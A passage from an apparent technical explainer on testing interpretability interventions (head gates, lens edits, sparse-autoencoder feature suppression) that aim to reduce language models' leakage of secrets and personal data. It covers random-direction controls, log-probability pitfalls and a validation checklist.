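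Switching the intervention off doesn't clear the stored values, which can influence later replies much as they influenced Bob in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. A reply that wandered off the subject also affects later ones because it stays in the prompt. An engineer could separate these two effects by reprocessing the transcript of a gated run from scratch with the gate off. If the next reply improves, the stored values were part of the problem; otherwise, the text probably was.

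Shorter interventions should have fewer side effects. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compared steering for a short stretch, sometimes a single token, with steering throughout, on four models and five tasks. At a similar degree of control, short steering often preserved more of the model's general ability. At the level of attention outputs, a strong edit at one position could sometimes approximate weaker edits at many. Short steering suits a trait such as tone, which the first few words of a reply can set, better than a secret such as "violin", which the model can attend to again at every new word.

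### When the reduction is itself a side effect

Leakage can also fall because an intervention damages the model generally, rather than because it acts on its chosen target. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this for personal data in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*. They fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on invented medical notes, each ending with a patient's name, ID number, phone number and email address. They trained a sparse autoencoder at each of three layers in each model. For each of the 36 combinations of model, layer and data type, they chose the feature whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the correct details.

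The intervention subtracted the chosen feature from the residual stream:

h′ = h − 2zw

Here, z measures how active the feature is, and w is its direction. Subtracting zw once would remove the feature, and subtracting it twice reverses it. As a control, the researchers replaced w with a random direction and kept the size of the change the same at every token.

Judged by log-probability alone, the intervention worked in 17 of the 36 cases, meaning that it lowered the average log-probability of the correct details by at least 0.3. The stricter test also used each token's rank in the model's list of predictions. The sum of the base-2 logarithms of these ranks had to rise by at least 1, where a token in first place counts 0 and a token in eighth place counts 3. On both measures, the chosen feature also had to have at least five times the effect of the random direction. Only one case passed the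 stricter test, and lowering the required ratio from five to two added only two more.

Random directions can succeed because of how a model computes probabilities. The log-probability of a token t is its own logit minus a term that depends on every token in the vocabulary:

log P(t) = z_t − log Σ exp(z_i)

In this formula, z stands for logits. Suppose a disturbance adds random amounts that average zero to the logits. The first term stays the same on average, but the second rises, because increasing a logit raises its exponential by more than an equal decrease lowers it. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies its exponential by 7.4, while subtracting 2 multiplies it by 0.14, and the average of the two is 3.8. Every token's log-probability therefore falls on average.

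Suppose the next digit of a phone number has a probability of 90%, and 1,000 other tokens share the remaining 10% equally. Adding a random amount, with a standard deviation of 2, to the logit of each other token increases their total weight before normalization about 7.4 times. The digit's probability then falls to about 55%, and its log-probability drops by 0.49, more than the 0.3 needed for success. But the digit is almost certainly still the most likely token, so a model that always picks the top token would still reveal it.

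Fine-tuning makes the bias stronger. It adjusted the weights to make these details probable, so most changes to the model's internal states will make them less probable.

In the middle tested layer of Gemma, random directions lowered the log-probability more than the chosen features did for all four types of data. For email addresses, the chosen feature had less than a tenth of the random direction's effect. The kind of random direction also mattered. For names at layer 8 of Llama, the chosen feature had a much larger effect than completely random directions, but a smaller effect than 14 of 20 directions taken from other features of the same autoencoder. Completely random directions are a weak baseline because the model may hardly use them.

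The successful case, for names at layer 16 of Llama, shows that the test can be passed. The chosen feature had about 2,000 times the effect of the random directions, and none of 20 other features had a similar effect. Scores on three tests of general and medical knowledge changed by at most one point. In two of the failed cases, the same kind of intervention lowered scores by between 12 and 34 points.

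The features might have done badly because Lee and colleagues chose and judged them by the same measure, so in a second experiment they chose features by how often the features were active just before the personal data. Of 150 such features, 146 had between half and twice the effect of a random change.

The other 35 interventions may still have made the data harder to extract, since a damaged model may well leak less, but Lee and colleagues didn't run extraction attacks. But the claim that the chosen features were specific to personal data failed. A reduction in leakage that comes from general damage will harm other abilities more and may disappear when the prompt changes.

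Nearly the same lesson applies to head gates, since closing many heads is also a large disturbance. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removing random heads suppressed recitation nearly as well as removing the chosen ones. But some gates do outperform random controls. When Zhu and colleagues blocked attention to the four tokens that turn off a model's thinking mode, blocking it in the chosen 5% of heads had at least 12 times the effect of blocking it in a random 5%.

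A lens edit that subtracts the direction for "violin" lowers the word's logit at that layer by construction, so a lens reading there will always make the edit look more effective than a random one. Because that reading doesn't show how the edit affects the story, the comparison with a random edit has to use the model's final predictions or, better, the finished text.

The two-choice test for thematic leaks doesn't use log-probability, so it avoids that problem, but it has a similar one. An incoherent story gives a reader few clues, and one that repeats a single word, as Gemma's output did after a strong lens edit, may give none. Accuracy would then fall towards 50%, and the gate would appear to work. A gate should therefore reduce accuracy more than random gates that harm the writing by the same amount.

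### Tests for a gate or a lens edit

These failures suggest a set of tests to run before relying on an intervention:

1. Repeat the intervention on random heads or directions. Match the number of heads, their depth and the size of the change in the output, as Gong and colleagues did with their 16 sets. Include some heads that the model clearly uses for other topics, because idle heads are too easy to beat.
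2. Record the secret's rank as well as its probability at each step. For a number or an address, do this for every token. Then sample many outputs, since a secret in second place will still appear in some of them.
3. Run the two-choice test. With 200 pairs of stories, guessing alone will usually give a score between 43% and 57%, so a score well outside that range in either direction counts as a leak. Have other readers rate the writing without knowing which stories came from the gated model.
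4. Read the model again with the intervention on, using a different lens from the one that guided it. The first lens may miss a secret that has merely changed form. Measure the remaining heads again as well, to find backups that have become important.
5. Run tasks that have nothing to do with the secret. They should include arithmetic, refusals, finding a fact in a long document and text with line breaks. One benchmark isn't enough, as the learned gates that kept up an agent's performance on one set of tasks lowered it sharply on another. Check other secrets too, because switching off a single head once made a model reveal a Social Security number.
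6. Hold conversations of at least ten turns with and without the intervention. Have a judge score the coherence of every reply, and subtract the first score from the last. A result near zero means that quality held steady, and a negative one means that it declined. Compare the two sets of conversations, since long ones may decline anyway, and repeat the two-choice test on text from the final turns.
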